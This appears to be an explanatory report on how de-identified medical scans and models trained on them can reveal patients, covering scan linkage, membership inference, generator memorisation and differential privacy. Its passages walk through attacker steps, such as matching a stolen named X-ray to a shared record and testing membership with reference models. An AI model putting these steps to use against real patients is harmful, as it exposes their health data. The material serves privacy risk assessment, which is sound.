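Soon after the 2019 experiment, *Why concern about facial recognition from brain scans is overblown*, an opinion piece on the neuroscience news site The Transmitter, argued that the risk was minimal and that researchers could protect people by masking their faces. The later evidence for this view is mostly about defaced scans. In the simulation, a stranger had very poor odds of identifying someone in a large population, and Pernet and colleagues point out that no database of named people's brains is widely available to search. Attackers also need a motive, and Schwarz and colleagues, who did much to draw attention to the risk, expect that the overwhelming majority of people who receive research scans will have no interest in identifying anyone.

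Most of the evidence that the risk is rising comes from intact scans. Match rates in small galleries rose from 27.5% with software from 2008 to 98% with a recent commercial system. Schwarz and colleagues cite a roughly twentyfold improvement in ordinary face recognition between 2013 and 2018. Public websites now offer face searches that once required a laboratory, and people keep posting photographs of themselves and others online.

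An intact head scan with thin slices can no longer be assumed to be anonymous, so a hospital should treat it much as it would treat a photograph of the patient. Using a current tool to replace the face in the scan removes most of the risk of recognition, and a stranger with no other information would then have little chance of naming the patient. Replacement protects Joan less well from someone who knows she is in the collection, has her photograph and can narrow the candidates to women of her age.

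An attacker can also wait for software that defeats the defacing method a hospital chose before it released a scan. According to Schwarz and colleagues, many large studies had already distributed head scans widely by 2021 without trying to prevent face recognition, and better defacing tools cannot protect the copies that other people hold.

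## Can scans that show no face be matched to a patient?

Joan Pritchard's chest CT stops below her face, so a defacing tool has nothing to remove. But the shapes of her ribs, collarbones and lungs are also distinctive and change slowly, so software can use them to recognise that two scans show the same patient. This matching, called linkage, reveals Joan's name only to someone who already has another scan with her name on it.

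### How a network learns to match scans

Most later work builds on *Deep learning-based patient re-identification is able to exploit the biometric nature* (2022), in which Packhäuser and colleagues used ChestX-ray14, a public US collection of 112,120 chest X-rays from 30,805 patients.

The researchers trained a siamese network, which runs two images through identical copies of a program. Each copy reduces its image to 128 numbers, and the network turns the differences between the two lists into a score from 0 to 1. The researchers trained it on about 400,000 pairs of X-rays from the same patient and as many from different patients, adjusting it until same-patient pairs scored close to 1 and the others close to 0. Whoever uses the network chooses a threshold, and any score above it counts as a match. A lower threshold finds more true matches but also produces more false ones.

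The team tested the network on 100,000 pairs of scans from patients it had not been trained on. It recognised 46,434 of the 50,000 same-patient pairs (93%) and wrongly matched 889 of the 50,000 different-patient pairs (1.8%). One version of the network recognised 97% of same-patient pairs taken less than a year apart and still recognised 86% of those taken twelve years apart.

The team also trained a network to search a collection for the X-ray most similar to a given one. The top result came from the same patient 99.6% of the time in ChestX-ray14, 94.4% in Stanford's CheXpert collection and 88.2% in a mixed set of COVID-19 images. The last two figures better indicate how well a real attack would work, because the team had not trained the network on images from those sources.

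### CT scans, and matching an X-ray to a CT

Tian, Ji and colleagues (2025), in *Towards All-in-One Medical Image Re-Identification*, trained a single model, MaMI, to match several kinds of scan. They compared it with others, including CLIP, a general-purpose image model that had no training in matching patients:

| Scans | Size of test | MaMI: right patient first | CLIP: right patient first |
|---|---|---|---|
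| Chest X-ray | 1,000 patients | 91% | 32% |
| Lung CT | part of a set of 2,460 scans | 95% | 93% |
| Abdominal CT, kidney cancer | 70 patients | 83% | 36% |
| Abdominal CT, liver cancer | 56 patients | 77% | 29% |
| Brain MRI | 20 patients | 85% | 68% |

The lung CT result is probably the least informative, although it looks the most worrying for Joan. A model that was not trained to match patients scored 93%, so many of the scans to be matched must look very alike, perhaps because the hospital took them days apart on the same machine. MaMI had also been trained on the collection that the lung scans came from, but not on the other four. The abdominal results are therefore a fairer indication of how well CT scans can be matched, though the tests were small.

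Tian and colleagues also used chest X-rays to search for CT scans of the same people, in a private dataset of 1,814 patients with respiratory disease. The model found the right CT 87% of the time, and 94% after extra training on pairs of X-rays and CTs. An attacker who has only an X-ray of Joan may therefore be able to find her CT. A CT examination normally begins with a scout image, a flat overview that resembles an X-ray. *Patient Re-Identification Based on Deep Metric Learning in Trunk Computed Tomography Images* describes a system that matches patients by this image alone, so a hospital that worries about X-rays should treat scout images the same way.

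### Brain scans with everything else removed

Beyond removing the face from a head scan, a hospital can delete everything except the brain. Sharma, Pölönen and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Dataset Linkage of Brain MRI using Image Similarity Measures*, showed that these scans can still be matched without training a neural network.

The researchers used scans of 227 people from two phases of a US Alzheimer's study, mostly taken one to three years apart. The first phase mainly used weaker scanners than the second. They used standard free software to strip each scan down to the brain, line it up with a standard brain and even out the brightness. They then measured how similar each pair of scans was, voxel by voxel. The scores fell into two clusters, and a program set the threshold for a match in the gap between them. Two of the four similarity measures separated same-person pairs from all others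 perfectly, even though some participants had developed dementia between scans.

The method was less reliable on five people scanned at eight sites. Poor images from two sites skewed the automatic threshold for one measure, which then treated 93% of pairs from different people as matches. A threshold taken from simulated scans fixed this but missed 13% of the true matches.

Some developers suggest sharing only the list of numbers that a model computes from each scan. According to *Quantifying privacy risks in foundation model representations of brain MRI*, this doesn't reliably prevent linkage either. The study tested five publicly available models on repeated scans from 150 people. The best match for a scan came from the right person 92% of the time with one model's numbers and 14% of the time with another's. Guessing would have been right less than 1% of the time. None of the models had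 been trained to recognise people. A hospital with repeat scans of its own patients could run the same test before releasing such numbers.

### What could make the results look too good

If the same patients appear in both the training and test data, a network may match their scans only because it has memorized them. Memorization does not explain the results here, because Packhäuser and colleagues used different patients for training and testing, and Sharma and colleagues did not train a model.

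Near-identical images in test data can make scans seem easier to match to patients than they are. In 2025, Nebbia and colleagues reported that general-purpose medical models could match eye images and chest X-rays to patients. Engelmann and colleagues replied in 2026 that the matches were explained by near-duplicates in the test data, such as several pictures from one visit.

Vargas Quiros, Bontempi and colleagues (2026) ran a more careful test in *Robust retinal identity matching for patient identity verification and retrieval*. They wanted to find photographs of the back of the eye that had been filed under the wrong patient. They trained a model on data from a Dutch study, removed near-duplicates from the test data, and tried the model on UK Biobank participants photographed at two visits. It ranked the correct eye first 97.2% of the time among about 4,300 eyes. So near-duplicates can't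 explain all matching, at least for eyes, although this model was trained for the task and the disputed models were not.

A network can also learn to recognise the machine or the hospital's image processing instead of the patient. In the Dutch data, limiting the search to images from one type of camera barely reduced the success rate, so the model was not relying on the camera. For chest X-rays, Packhäuser and colleagues suspected that their images might contain patterns left by the hospital's processing. Paul, Shovo and Sidibé (2026), in *LAPIS*, later tested matching on slightly blurred copies of the same collection. The chance that a same-patient pair scored above a different-patient pair was 0.961 in their main test and 0.921 when the different-patient pairs had been taken in similar ways. Differences in scanning conditions therefore helped somewhat, but most of the success remained without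 them.

The searcher's most important advantage in the tests by Tian, Sharma and Vargas Quiros and their colleagues was that everyone being searched for had another scan in the collection. An attacker with Joan's X-ray usually doesn't know whether she is in the collection.

### MirrorNet does not turn a scan into a photograph

*MirrorNet* (Simkó, 2026) describes a model that generates an image of a patient's face from a slice of their pelvic CT, and concludes that a de-identified scan is "in effect, a photograph of the patient".

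Simkó's experiment can't show that scans without a face can be matched to a patient, because it included no photographs of the patients. Simkó took pelvic CTs from 180 people and assigned each one a photograph of an unrelated man from a public collection of faces. The model learned these arbitrary pairs. Nothing in a new patient's pelvis could indicate which photograph Simkó had assigned to that scan. Any resemblance between the model's output and the assigned photograph must come from chance, from features men's faces have in common, or from some unintended pattern in the pairing.

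The evidence of resemblance is also weak. The drawn faces differed from the assigned ones by an average of 0.163 on a brightness scale from 0 to 1. Simkó does not say how much an average male face would have differed from the assigned ones, and did not test whether anyone could pick the right man from a line-up. A proper test would need real photographs of the scanned patients, collected with their consent.

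### From a match to Joan's name

Suppose thieves steal files from Joan's former employer, including a chest X-ray taken at a health check in 2013 and stored under her name. The hospital has also given a developer a chest X-ray from her visit in March 2025, along with her CT, under the code P-08813.

A thief who also has a copy of the developer's collection compares the 2013 X-ray with every image in it. P-08813 gets the highest score. That record shows that the patient had a clot in the lung, has a pacemaker and was back in hospital 107 days later. If the match is right, the thief now knows all of this about Joan. The hospital removed every identifier correctly, and it could not have known about the employer's X-ray.

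The match might fail. The two images are twelve years apart, and if Joan got her pacemaker in between, it appears in only one of them. Packhäuser and colleagues found that their network performed well on images with foreign objects, but that test included no pairs in which only one image contained one.

To get this far, the thief needs:

1. A scan with Joan's name on it, showing roughly the same part of her body. A written report might sometimes do instead, since *Selective Linkage Precision for Released Medical Vision-Language Models* (2026) studies software that links images to reports.
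2. A copy of the shared collection, or a way to run software on it.
3. A matching program. Free tools are enough for brain MRI, and anyone with the skill can train a network for chest X-rays on public data. Vargas Quiros and colleagues plan to give their eye-matching model only to verified users who sign a licence.
4. Some way of judging whether the best match is right, such as knowing Joan's age or that she was treated at this hospital.

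An insurer may meet the first condition without stealing anything, if it received a scan with a claim. An attacker who has broken into a hospital could have millions of named scans. But if that hospital also shared the data, the attacker can probably read Joan's diagnosis in the stolen files and has little reason to match scans. Matching reveals most when the named scan comes from a different source.

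Having seen a scan before is much less useful for identifying the patient than having a copy of it. Fink, Romer and colleagues tested radiologists' memory for chest X-rays under conditions meant to make remembering easier. The radiologists recognised half of the X-rays they had seen before, but also wrongly reported having seen 20.2% of the new ones. They gave a correct identifier in only 1.3% of cases.

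Linking scans can do some harm even without a name, because it combines details about a patient from several collections. It could also reconnect image series in the RSNA aneurysm dataset, whose creators gave each series its own code to keep them apart. People with many scans are the most exposed, and they tend to be sicker. In Paul and colleagues' data, 50% of images from patients with repeat X-rays showed a disease or abnormality, compared with 27% of images from patients with only one X-ray.

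### Why false matches pile up

In Packhäuser and colleagues' test, the network had a false-match rate of 1.8%, and 98% of the pairs it called matches were correct. But in half of the test pairs, both scans came from the same patient. In a search of a large archive for one patient's scans, almost every comparison is with a stranger's scan, so the same false-match rate would make a much larger share of the matches wrong.

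Suppose an archive holds one X-ray each from a million patients, including Joan. The network has a 93% chance of flagging her image, and it will also flag 1.778% of the other 999,999, or about 17,780 strangers. The odds improve if the attacker can rule people out by other means:

| Images compared with Joan's | Strangers wrongly flagged | Share of flagged images that are Joan's |
|---|---|---|
| Archive of 1,000,000 patients | 17,780 | 0.005% |
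| Collection the size of Stanford's, 19,402 patients | 345 | 0.3% |
| The 160 women of her age in that collection | 2.8 | 25% |
| The 8 of them with a pacemaker | 0.1 | 88% |

The last two rows probably overstate the attacker's chances, because the test compared randomly chosen patients, many of whom differed in sex and age. Women of 71 are harder to tell apart from one another. Even so, a match that is almost useless by itself can become convincing when combined with the age and medical details that the hospital released with the image.

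An attacker who is sure that Joan is in the collection can also ignore the threshold and take the top result. Joan's own image then only has to score higher than the strangers' images, which is how a search can be right 99.6% of the time even when a threshold flags hundreds of strangers. (The search network also worked on sharper images.) But a search returns a top result even when the collection has no image of the person. If an insurer looked up 10,000 customers in a collection that contained 100 of them, at least 9,900 of the top results would be wrong.

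A stricter threshold would remove many of these errors, but the attacker can't easily tell how many are left. Vargas Quiros and colleagues compared thresholds that each rejected 5 in 1,000 true matches. The model wrongly accepted 0.4 in 1,000 images from strangers in the Dutch study and 9.3 in 1,000 in UK Biobank.

A method that makes no errors in a small test could still make many in a large archive. Comparing each of Sharma and colleagues' 227 first scans with the second scans of everyone else gives 51,302 pairs of different people. If none of them was a false match, the true false-match rate could still be as high as about 1 in 17,000. At that rate, a search of a million brain scans would wrongly flag nearly 60 scans of other people.

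### Altering the image to hide the patient

A hospital could try to alter the anatomy shown in a scan just enough to prevent matching while keeping the signs of disease. Tian and colleagues trained a program to do this to chest X-rays. MaMI's success rate fell from 91% to 21%, while a disease classifier's accuracy fell only from 81.2% to 80.7%.

These figures probably overstate the protection. A 21% success rate is still far above the 0.1% or so expected from guessing among 1,000 patients. The matching programs also had not been trained on altered images. An attacker could run the alteration program on public X-rays, then train a new network to match the altered images.

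Paul and colleagues tested their own method, LAPIS, against attackers who do exactly this. LAPIS compresses an X-ray into a grid of numbers, with the features that distinguish patients concentrated in a small part of it. It replaces that part with a blend from two other patients and rebuilds the picture. The team altered X-rays from 7,588 patients and compared the method with PriCheXy-Net, an earlier program that slightly warps the image:

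| Released X-rays | Linking to another X-ray of the same patient (0.5 is chance) | Finding the original image | Diagnostic AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.974 | 100% | 0.812 |
| Compressed and rebuilt, nothing replaced | 0.961 | 94.3% | 0.798 |
| PriCheXy-Net | 0.826 | 22.4% | 0.768 |
| LAPIS | 0.791 | 34.7% | 0.786 |

The last column shows how well a model trained on the released images could diagnose disease in real ones. Paul and colleagues report a loss of 0.012 from LAPIS, measured against the rebuilt images. A hospital would be releasing LAPIS images in place of its originals, so the relevant loss is 0.026. Among conditions with enough test patients for a reliable comparison, LAPIS lowered the score most for emphysema, a lung disease that shows up as faint changes in texture. The score was 0.034 lower than with the rebuilt images, which would matter to a developer working on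 that disease.

LAPIS makes it harder to link two visits by the same patient, while PriCheXy-Net is better at hiding which image an altered X-ray came from. Neither stops a newly trained attacker. PriCheXy-Net scored 0.577, close to chance, in its creators' tests. Paul and colleagues attribute the gap between that score and their own results to their harder task of matching separate visits. That can't fully explain the gap, because PriCheXy-Net scored 0.784 when they tested it on matching an altered X-ray to its own original. The two groups also used different attacking programs, so a hospital can't rely on a score obtained against only one of them.

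Matching is still useful to an attacker at a score of 0.791. Suppose the attacker has narrowed the search to the eight women of Joan's age with pacemakers, and that matching scores follow bell curves. The top result would be Joan about 88% of the time with the original X-rays and about 43% of the time with LAPIS, compared with 12.5% for a random guess.

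## Can a trained model reveal whose scans it learned from?

A hospital worried about scans being matched to patients could keep the scans and release only a model trained on them. The model file contains no images, only numbers adjusted during training. Those numbers depend on the scans, so an attacker can sometimes use the model's answers to work out whether a particular patient's data was in the training set, which is called membership inference. A model that generates images can also reproduce a training scan.

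### Testing for one patient

Diagnostic models usually attach a confidence to each answer, such as a 96% chance of a clot. Training raises the model's confidence in the right answers for its training scans, so its confidence tends to be slightly higher for those than for similar scans from other patients. High confidence alone is weak evidence that a scan was in the training data, because any good model will give an obvious clot a high score. The attacker also has to find out how confident a model trained without Joan's scan would be.

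Suppose the attacker has a copy of her chest CT and can use a hospital's clot detector:

1. The attacker trains a set of reference models on similar scans, and adds Joan's CT to the training data of half of them.
2. The attacker runs Joan's CT through all the reference models. Those that trained without it give a typical score of 88%, and those that trained with it give 95%.
3. The attacker submits Joan's CT to the hospital's model, which gives 96%.
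4. The attacker works out how likely a score of 96% would be from each kind of model.

With a moderate spread in the scores, 96% is about 15 times as likely from a model that trained on Joan's CT. (This assumes bell curves with a standard deviation of 0.5, after converting the percentages to log-odds.)

*Membership Inference Attacks against Machine Learning Models* (2016) describes an early attack for inferring whether a particular record was in a model's training data. It was over 70% accurate on models trained on Texas hospital discharge records. A later version needed more than 100 reference models for comparison, but a newer one needs only one or two.

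In *Disparate privacy risks from medical AI* (*Nature*, 2026), Knolle, Menten and colleagues used the newer version of the attack against two public chest X-ray models, one trained on Stanford's CheXpert collection and the other on MIMIC-CXR, from a Boston hospital. Their only reference model was a third public one, so they didn't have to train any models, and an attacker could do the same on an ordinary computer. The attack reached an AUROC of 0.61 against the Stanford model and 0.65 against the Boston one, where 0.5 is chance. Both tests compared Stanford images with Boston images, so differences between the hospitals may explain part of the success, though a real attacker could benefit from those differences too.

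According to a university press release (Hellmich, 2026), an attacker needs access to the model, perhaps through a hospital network; the patient's data, perhaps from a cyberattack; and computers running models based on similar data. The patient's data need not be complete. Knolle and colleagues found that age, sex, main complaints and vital signs were enough for some emergency patients. Federated learning does not prevent the attack, because the attack targets the finished model.

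Models trained on few patients are easier to attack. *Evaluating Frontier AI Agents as Autonomous Clinical Security Auditors* (2026) attributes this to overfitting, where a model does much better on its training data than on new data. The wider that gap, the more an attacker can use the model's confidence to work out whose scans it was trained on.

### When membership gives away a diagnosis

Someone who has a patient's CT scan can already see any clot it shows. Learning that a model was trained on that scan tells them something new about the patient only if the people in the training data had something in common that the scan doesn't show.

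If a model was trained on every chest CT from one hospital, knowing that Joan's scan was in the training set would reveal that she had been a patient there. With a collection like Stanford's, the same knowledge would reveal that her doctors had suspected a pulmonary embolism. Knolle and colleagues give a more serious example, a model that uses routine blood tests to predict whether immunotherapy will work against a patient's cancer. Everyone in that training set had cancer, even if their blood tests looked unremarkable. Hellmich describes a hypothetical case in which an insurer learns that a patient was in such a training set years after successful treatment and raises the patient's premiums. Nobody seems to have documented a real case.

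As with matching scans, how much a positive result proves depends on what the attacker knew beforehand. Suppose an attack detects half of the people in the training data and wrongly flags 1% of everyone else. If one in 1,000 candidates was in the training data, a flagged person has about a 5% chance of having been in it. If the attacker already put the chance at 50%, a positive result raises it to 98%. Membership inference is therefore a poor way to search a population for cancer patients, but it could confirm a suspicion about one person.

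### What an average hides

Researchers usually test this attack on one model and report a single score for all patients. Knolle and colleagues wanted a score for each patient. They used seven datasets: two of chest X-rays and one each of mammograms, skin photographs, eye images, electrocardiograms and emergency department records. For each dataset they trained 200 models, each on a random half of the patients, so about 100 models had trained on any given patient's data and about 100 had not.

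They measured how far apart the two groups' confidence scores were for each record. If μ₁ and σ₁ are the mean and standard deviation for the models that trained on the record, and μ₀ and σ₀ are those for the rest, the attack's AUROC for that record is

Φ((μ₁ − μ₀) / √(σ₁² + σ₀²))

where Φ gives the share of a standard bell curve that lies below a value. For Joan's CT in the example above, this comes to 0.91. Each patient's score was the highest among that patient's records, because an attacker needs to succeed with only one.

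In all seven datasets, the attack performed close to guessing overall, but a small group of patients was highly exposed. For some of them, the attack was almost always right. Chance can't explain this, because with 100 models on each side, a record that had no effect on the models would rarely score more than 0.1 from 0.5. Even the most extreme of several hundred thousand such records should stay near 0.7.

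These patients barely change the average because there are so few of them. If ten patients out of 10,000 have a score of 0.99 and the rest have 0.50, the average is 0.5005. A hospital that saw only this average would conclude that the model was safe, but an attacker could identify those ten as members almost every time. Under the bell-curve assumption, even a score of 0.95 lets an attacker detect a patient's membership half the time with a false positive rate of 1%.

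The patient scores are for a well-equipped attacker who knows how models behave with and without each record. An attacker with only one reference model would do worse. But the main tests used small networks and shrank the images to 64 by 64 pixels, which probably made the attack harder. None of the datasets contained CT or MRI scans, so we can't tell from the study how many patients like Joan a CT model would expose.

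### Unusual patients and larger models

The most exposed records often came from groups with few members in the training data. Among the mammograms, images with findings suspicious of cancer appeared in the most exposed 1% almost 13 times as often as their numbers would predict, even though the models were trained only to judge breast density and had no access to tumour findings. Images of extremely dense breasts, which are also uncommon, appeared there more than eight times as often as expected.

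In the emergency records, the most exposed 1% contained 31% more records from Black patients than expected, 18% more from cancer patients and 126% more from patients on Medicaid, the US insurance programme for people with low incomes. Group size explains only part of these differences, since its correlation with exposure was weak to moderate.

Larger models exposed more people. With the smallest network, no skin photograph reached a score of 0.95. The share rose to one in 10,000 with a larger network, one in 1,000 with the largest, and one in ten when the largest used 128-pixel images instead of 64-pixel ones. The biggest increase coincided with the change in image size, so the number of adjustable values in a model can't fully explain the trend. The team also kept the training settings chosen for the smallest network, and better settings might have reduced the exposure. The trend was similar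 for the Stanford X-rays, but the attack was less successful.

Knolle and colleagues link their results to a theory that a model must memorise some unusual cases to perform as well as possible on new patients. A model that has seen one example of a rare disease can learn about it only from that patient. If the theory is right, developers can't remove all of the risk by preventing overfitting. Consistent with this, the team took steps to prevent overfitting and still found exposed patients.

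### When a training patient comes back

Memorisation can harm a patient even when nobody attacks the model. Knolle, Menten and colleagues (2026), in *Memorisation bias in medical AI*, trained models on patients' older records and tested them on the same patients' later ones. When a patient returned with a new condition, models that had trained on that patient's earlier data were more likely to miss it. Their predictions had shifted towards the patient's earlier state of health.

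The effect was small on average, but for some records it changed the predicted probability of a condition by more than 70 percentage points. In one collection of electrocardiograms, it was still detectable more than 25 years later. Hospitals often use models on the population that supplied the training data. Germany's breast screening programme, for example, uses a model trained on 1.2 million of its own mammograms. De-identification makes the problem harder to avoid, because the hospital can't easily tell which returning patients were in the training data.

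An attacker who has a different record from the same patient can sometimes tell that the patient's data was used in training, but much less often than with the original record. With a random forest, a common type of model for tables of health data, the researchers detected an effect on 94% of the training records but only 2.3% of later records from the same patients. An old X-ray of Joan would therefore be a poor substitute for the one in the training set.

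### What the foundation model commentary adds

A foundation model is a large model that developers train on a broad collection of data and then adapt to many tasks. In March 2026, *npj Digital Medicine* published an article on the privacy risks of such models in medical imaging. According to AuntMinnie's *Researchers optimistic on healthcare AI privacy risk fixes*, the article was a commentary by a group led by Rui Santos of the Spross Research Institute in Zurich, although The Week presented it as a new study.

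The commentary discusses an earlier study of eye images, and the two news reports differ on what that study's main figure measures. AuntMinnie reports that the models predicted traits such as age and sex with up to 94% accuracy. The Week quotes the commentary, which gives 94% as a re-identification rate. The quotation is better evidence of what Santos and colleagues wrote, but not of what the original researchers measured.

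Neither version shows that someone could use a model to identify the patients whose scans it was trained on. A model can match two pictures of the same eye without having trained on either, so a hospital can't prevent this kind of linkage by leaving a patient out of the training data. Santos and colleagues think linkage is unlikely to happen by accident, and propose privacy audits, updated laws and training methods that limit what a model retains.

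### Generators that copy their training scans

Developers can train a model to produce new scans and share those instead of the real ones. These synthetic images don't depict any real patient if the model has learned only general anatomy. RSNA describes them as part of the solution to AI's privacy problems.

Many image generators are diffusion models, which start with random noise and remove it step by step until an image remains. They learn by removing noise added to training images. If there are few training images, or training goes on too long, a model can learn to reproduce those images.

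Dar, Seyfarth and colleagues (2024), in *Unconditional Latent Diffusion Models Memorize Patient Imaging Data*, trained such models on four collections, and had each model produce as many images as it had trained on. A separate program then looked for copies, including rotated or flipped ones. On average, the models had memorised 37.2% of the training scans, and 68.7% of the generated images were copies. Here are the results for the models built with MONAI, the toolkit that UK Biobank also offers on its platform:

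| Training data | Number of scans | Training scans memorised | Generated images that were copies | Copies after training on varied scans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heart CT, small sections | 242 | 40.5% | 83.1% | 76.3% |
| Knee MRI | 904 | 48.2% | 87.4% | 61.5% |
| Brain MRI | 1,000 | 30.8% | 51.0% | 6.4% |
| Chest X-ray | 10,000 | 32.6% | 54.5% | 7.3% |

For the last column, the team randomly flipped and slightly rotated the scans during training. This worked well for the X-rays. The program still counted 5.6% of the training X-rays as memorised, but it also wrongly flagged 5.9% of X-rays that the original model had never seen, so many of the remaining matches may be false. The improvement for brain MRI is less useful, because many of the new images looked unrealistic.

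Most of the X-ray copies were imperfect. Two experts examined 50 of them. Apart from changes such as rotation or brightness, one expert judged six to be exact and the other judged 13. Both rejected six, and said the rest differed from the originals in small structures such as blood vessels. An imperfect copy could still be enough for the matching software described earlier, if the attacker has a named scan of the patient.

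Using more training data lowers the proportion of patients a model memorises, but can increase the number memorised. When Dar and colleagues went from 5,000 X-rays to 20,000 and kept the number of passes through the data the same, the proportion of X-rays memorised fell from about 54% to 18%, but the number rose from about 2,700 to 3,500. Shorter training on the 20,000 X-rays reduced the proportion to 5.7%.

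The type of generator also matters. A generative adversarial network (GAN) trains one network to produce images and another to tell them from real ones. Dar and colleagues found no convincing copies among the X-rays from the GAN they tested. *Overview of the ImageCLEFmedical 2026 GANs task* (Andrei, Constantin and colleagues, 2026) reports a contest in which teams tried to tell which of 2,140 real lung CT slices a different GAN had trained on. No team did better than chance, including one that had seemed to do extremely well on practice data. The result is reassuring about that GAN, but it is an average over all slices, and the *Nature* study shows that an average can easily hide a few exposed patients.

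### Do synthetic scans solve the problem?

Synthetic scans don't solve the problem by themselves, because a hospital can't assume that they aren't copies of the real scans the model learned from. *Protecting patient privacy in clinical foundation models* (2026) describes a hypothetical user who asks a public model for an ordinary brain MRI and receives a near-replica of a real patient's scan. The user knows nothing about the patient and isn't trying to attack the model.

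A hospital can compare each synthetic image with the training scans and discard the copies, but only if the comparison detects them. *LCMem* (2025) criticises existing detectors as inconsistent and overconfident, and points out that a generator can leak a patient's identity through a new view of the same anatomy, which a search for identical pictures may miss. Scardace, Guarnera and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing Patient Privacy in Medical Generative Models*, built a detector for brain MRI that beat existing ones by an average of 33 percentage points on a standard accuracy measure. This should improve future checks, but it also gives reason to doubt some earlier ones. Releasing the generator itself is riskier than releasing a fixed set of images, because anyone can then produce images that the hospital never checked.

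Rare diseases present a further difficulty. In *A Data-Interventional Framework for Auditing Privacy and Fairness in Generative Medical Imaging*, Dombrowski and Kainz (2026) inserted small artificial features into a few training images. Ideally, a model would learn to add such a feature to new anatomy, but their diffusion models either reproduced the whole training image that contained the feature or left the feature out. Unusual prompts made copying more likely, and ordinary prompts tended to suppress the feature.

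A developer who asks for synthetic scans of a rare disease might therefore get near-copies of real patients' scans, or scans without the disease. Real diseases vary more than an inserted shape, and a model trained on many examples should do better. But developers who have many examples have less need for synthetic ones.

Sellers of synthetic data may call it private because they removed names from the training data. *From task-specific networks to foundation models in diabetes care*, a review of AI for health data other than scans, warns that people often confuse such de-identification with differential privacy. De-identification changes the records, but a generator trained on them can still reproduce whatever remains. Differential privacy limits what the training procedure can reveal.

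### What differential privacy guarantees

Let D be a training collection that includes Joan's data, and D′ the same collection without it. Training involves random choices, so the procedure M could produce many different models from either collection. Let S be any set of possible models. Training is (ε, δ)-differentially private if

Pr[M(D) in S] ≤ e^ε Pr[M(D′) in S] + δ

for every S and every such pair of collections, including with D and D′ swapped. A smaller ε means that one person's data can make less difference. Developers usually set δ to a tiny number, which allows for a small departure from the main limit.

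This leads directly to a limit on membership inference. Let S contain every model that would lead the attacker to declare that Joan was in the training data. If she was, the chance of getting such a model is the attacker's true-positive rate. If she wasn't, it is the false-positive rate. So

true-positive rate ≤ e^ε × false-positive rate + δ

With δ near zero, ε = 1 and 1% false positives, the attacker can detect Joan at most 2.718 × 1%, or about 2.7%, of the time. With ε = 8, the same formula gives 2,981%, which is no limit at all. Applying the definition to the models that would make the attacker say "no" gives a second limit, 99.97%, which is hardly better. The table shows the stricter of the two limits in each case:

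| ε | Highest true-positive rate with 1% false positives | With 0.1% false positives |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.6% | 0.16% |
| 1 | 2.7% | 0.27% |
| 2 | 7.4% | 0.74% |
| 4 | 55% | 5.5% |
| 8 | 99.97% | 99.97% |

The limits hold regardless of the attacker's computing power or other knowledge of Joan. They are worst cases, so a model with ε = 8 may resist every known attack. Someone who knows exactly how the developer added randomness can calculate a tighter limit. If the whole training run were equivalent to adding bell-curve noise once, ε = 8 with δ = 0.00001 would limit an attack to a true positive rate of about 25% at a false positive rate of 1%. A developer who claims a tighter limit should publish the calculation, because ε alone doesn't establish it.

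It also matters whether the guarantee covers a record or a patient. If Joan has three scans in the collection and the guarantee of ε = 1 applies to each scan separately, her guarantee weakens to ε = 3. That raises the limit from 2.7% to 20%. When Knolle and colleagues trained with ε = 1 per record in their *Nature* study, some patients' scores exceeded the limit for a single record. This was consistent with the guarantee, because that limit doesn't apply to patients with several records.

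Differential privacy doesn't stop a model from revealing general facts, so an insurer could still use one to set Joan's premiums.

### Training with clipped, noisy gradients

To train a model with differential privacy, a developer changes how each scan affects it. In ordinary training, the program calculates a gradient for each scan, which is a list of small changes to the model's numbers that would reduce its error on that scan. It then averages the gradients for a batch of scans and adjusts the model. The private version works like this:

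1. Choose a random batch of scans.
2. Calculate a separate gradient for each scan, or for each patient if the guarantee is to cover patients.
3. Shrink any gradient whose overall length exceeds a fixed limit. This is clipping.
4. Add the gradients together, then add random noise in proportion to the limit.
5. Divide by the batch size and adjust the model.

Each training step reveals a little more about the scans, so the developer tracks the total ε and stops before it exceeds the chosen value. The method leaves the scans unchanged, though some press coverage describes it as adding noise to the training data.

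Clipping limits how far one scan can move the model, and the noise hides whether that scan was used. Both also make learning harder, especially for rare findings. Suppose a batch has 1,000 scans, the clipping limit is 1 and the noise has a standard deviation of 1.1. If 300 scans show a common finding and all push the model the same way, their combined push can reach 300, far more than the noise. A disease present in one scan out of 1,000 contributes a push of at most 1 in a typical batch, which is less than the noise's standard deviation. Repeating the training step many times lets the signal build up, but each repetition adds to ε.

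### How much accuracy it costs

In the *Nature* study, stronger protection made the attack less successful for all patients. Knolle and colleagues are optimistic that protected models can still perform well, and cite research, including work on medical images, in which models with strong privacy guarantees performed almost as well as unprotected ones. They believe better tuning would have made their own protected models more accurate. Hospitals have been slow to adopt the method, according to Physics World's *Privacy risks from medical AI are greater than previously thought*.

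Dombrowski and Kainz are more pessimistic about image generators. They say that differential privacy usually makes synthetic data less useful for training other models, and that it has yet to prove itself at scale on high-resolution images. One entry in the contest that Andrei and colleagues organised is a partial counterexample. A team from the Georgia Institute of Technology trained a generator of lung CT slices, 256 pixels square, with and without differential privacy. The protected version had ε = 5.64:

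| | Without differential privacy | With differential privacy |
|---|---|---|
| Difference from real slices (lower is better) | 0.339 | 0.329 |
| AUROC of membership inference (0.5 is chance) | 0.80 | 0.69 |

Image quality didn't suffer, perhaps because clipping also discourages overfitting. But the quality score measures how closely the synthetic slices resemble real ones as a group, not how well a model trained on them would diagnose patients.

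The guarantee of ε = 5.64 could also cover only single slices, because the organisers gave the teams no patient identifiers. The 10,000 training slices came from 149 patients, about 67 each. For a patient with 67 slices, the guarantee weakens to about ε = 378, which is effectively no protection.

Andrei and colleagues conclude that nearly all the generators that produced realistic images leaked patients' identities, with or without differential privacy, but their evidence is weak. They assigned each of 5,000 synthetic slices to the most similar training patient and counted how many patients received at least one. With so many slices and only 149 patients, random assignment would also have given practically every patient at least one. A fair test would have included patients whose scans were not used to train the generators.

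Differential privacy is likely to reduce accuracy most for small patient groups. Knolle and colleagues expect some unavoidable trade-off between privacy and performance, particularly for rare diseases, because a model needs to learn from unusual patients and differential privacy limits how much it can learn from each one. Accuracy should fall much less for large groups, such as women or older patients. An overall accuracy figure can hide this difference. If a model trained with differential privacy stopped recognising a disease that affects one patient in 1,000, its overall accuracy could fall by only 0.1 percentage points.

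## When does the law treat a shared scan as personal data?

The chance of identifying Joan Pritchard from her chest CT depends on who has the scan and what they already know about her. Privacy law uses that chance to classify the scan as either personal data or anonymous. If it is personal data, the hospital and the developer have duties to Joan, such as telling her how they use it. If it is anonymous, most of those duties do not apply, and the contract is almost the only limit on what the developer can do with it.

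### EDPS v SRB: one file, two answers

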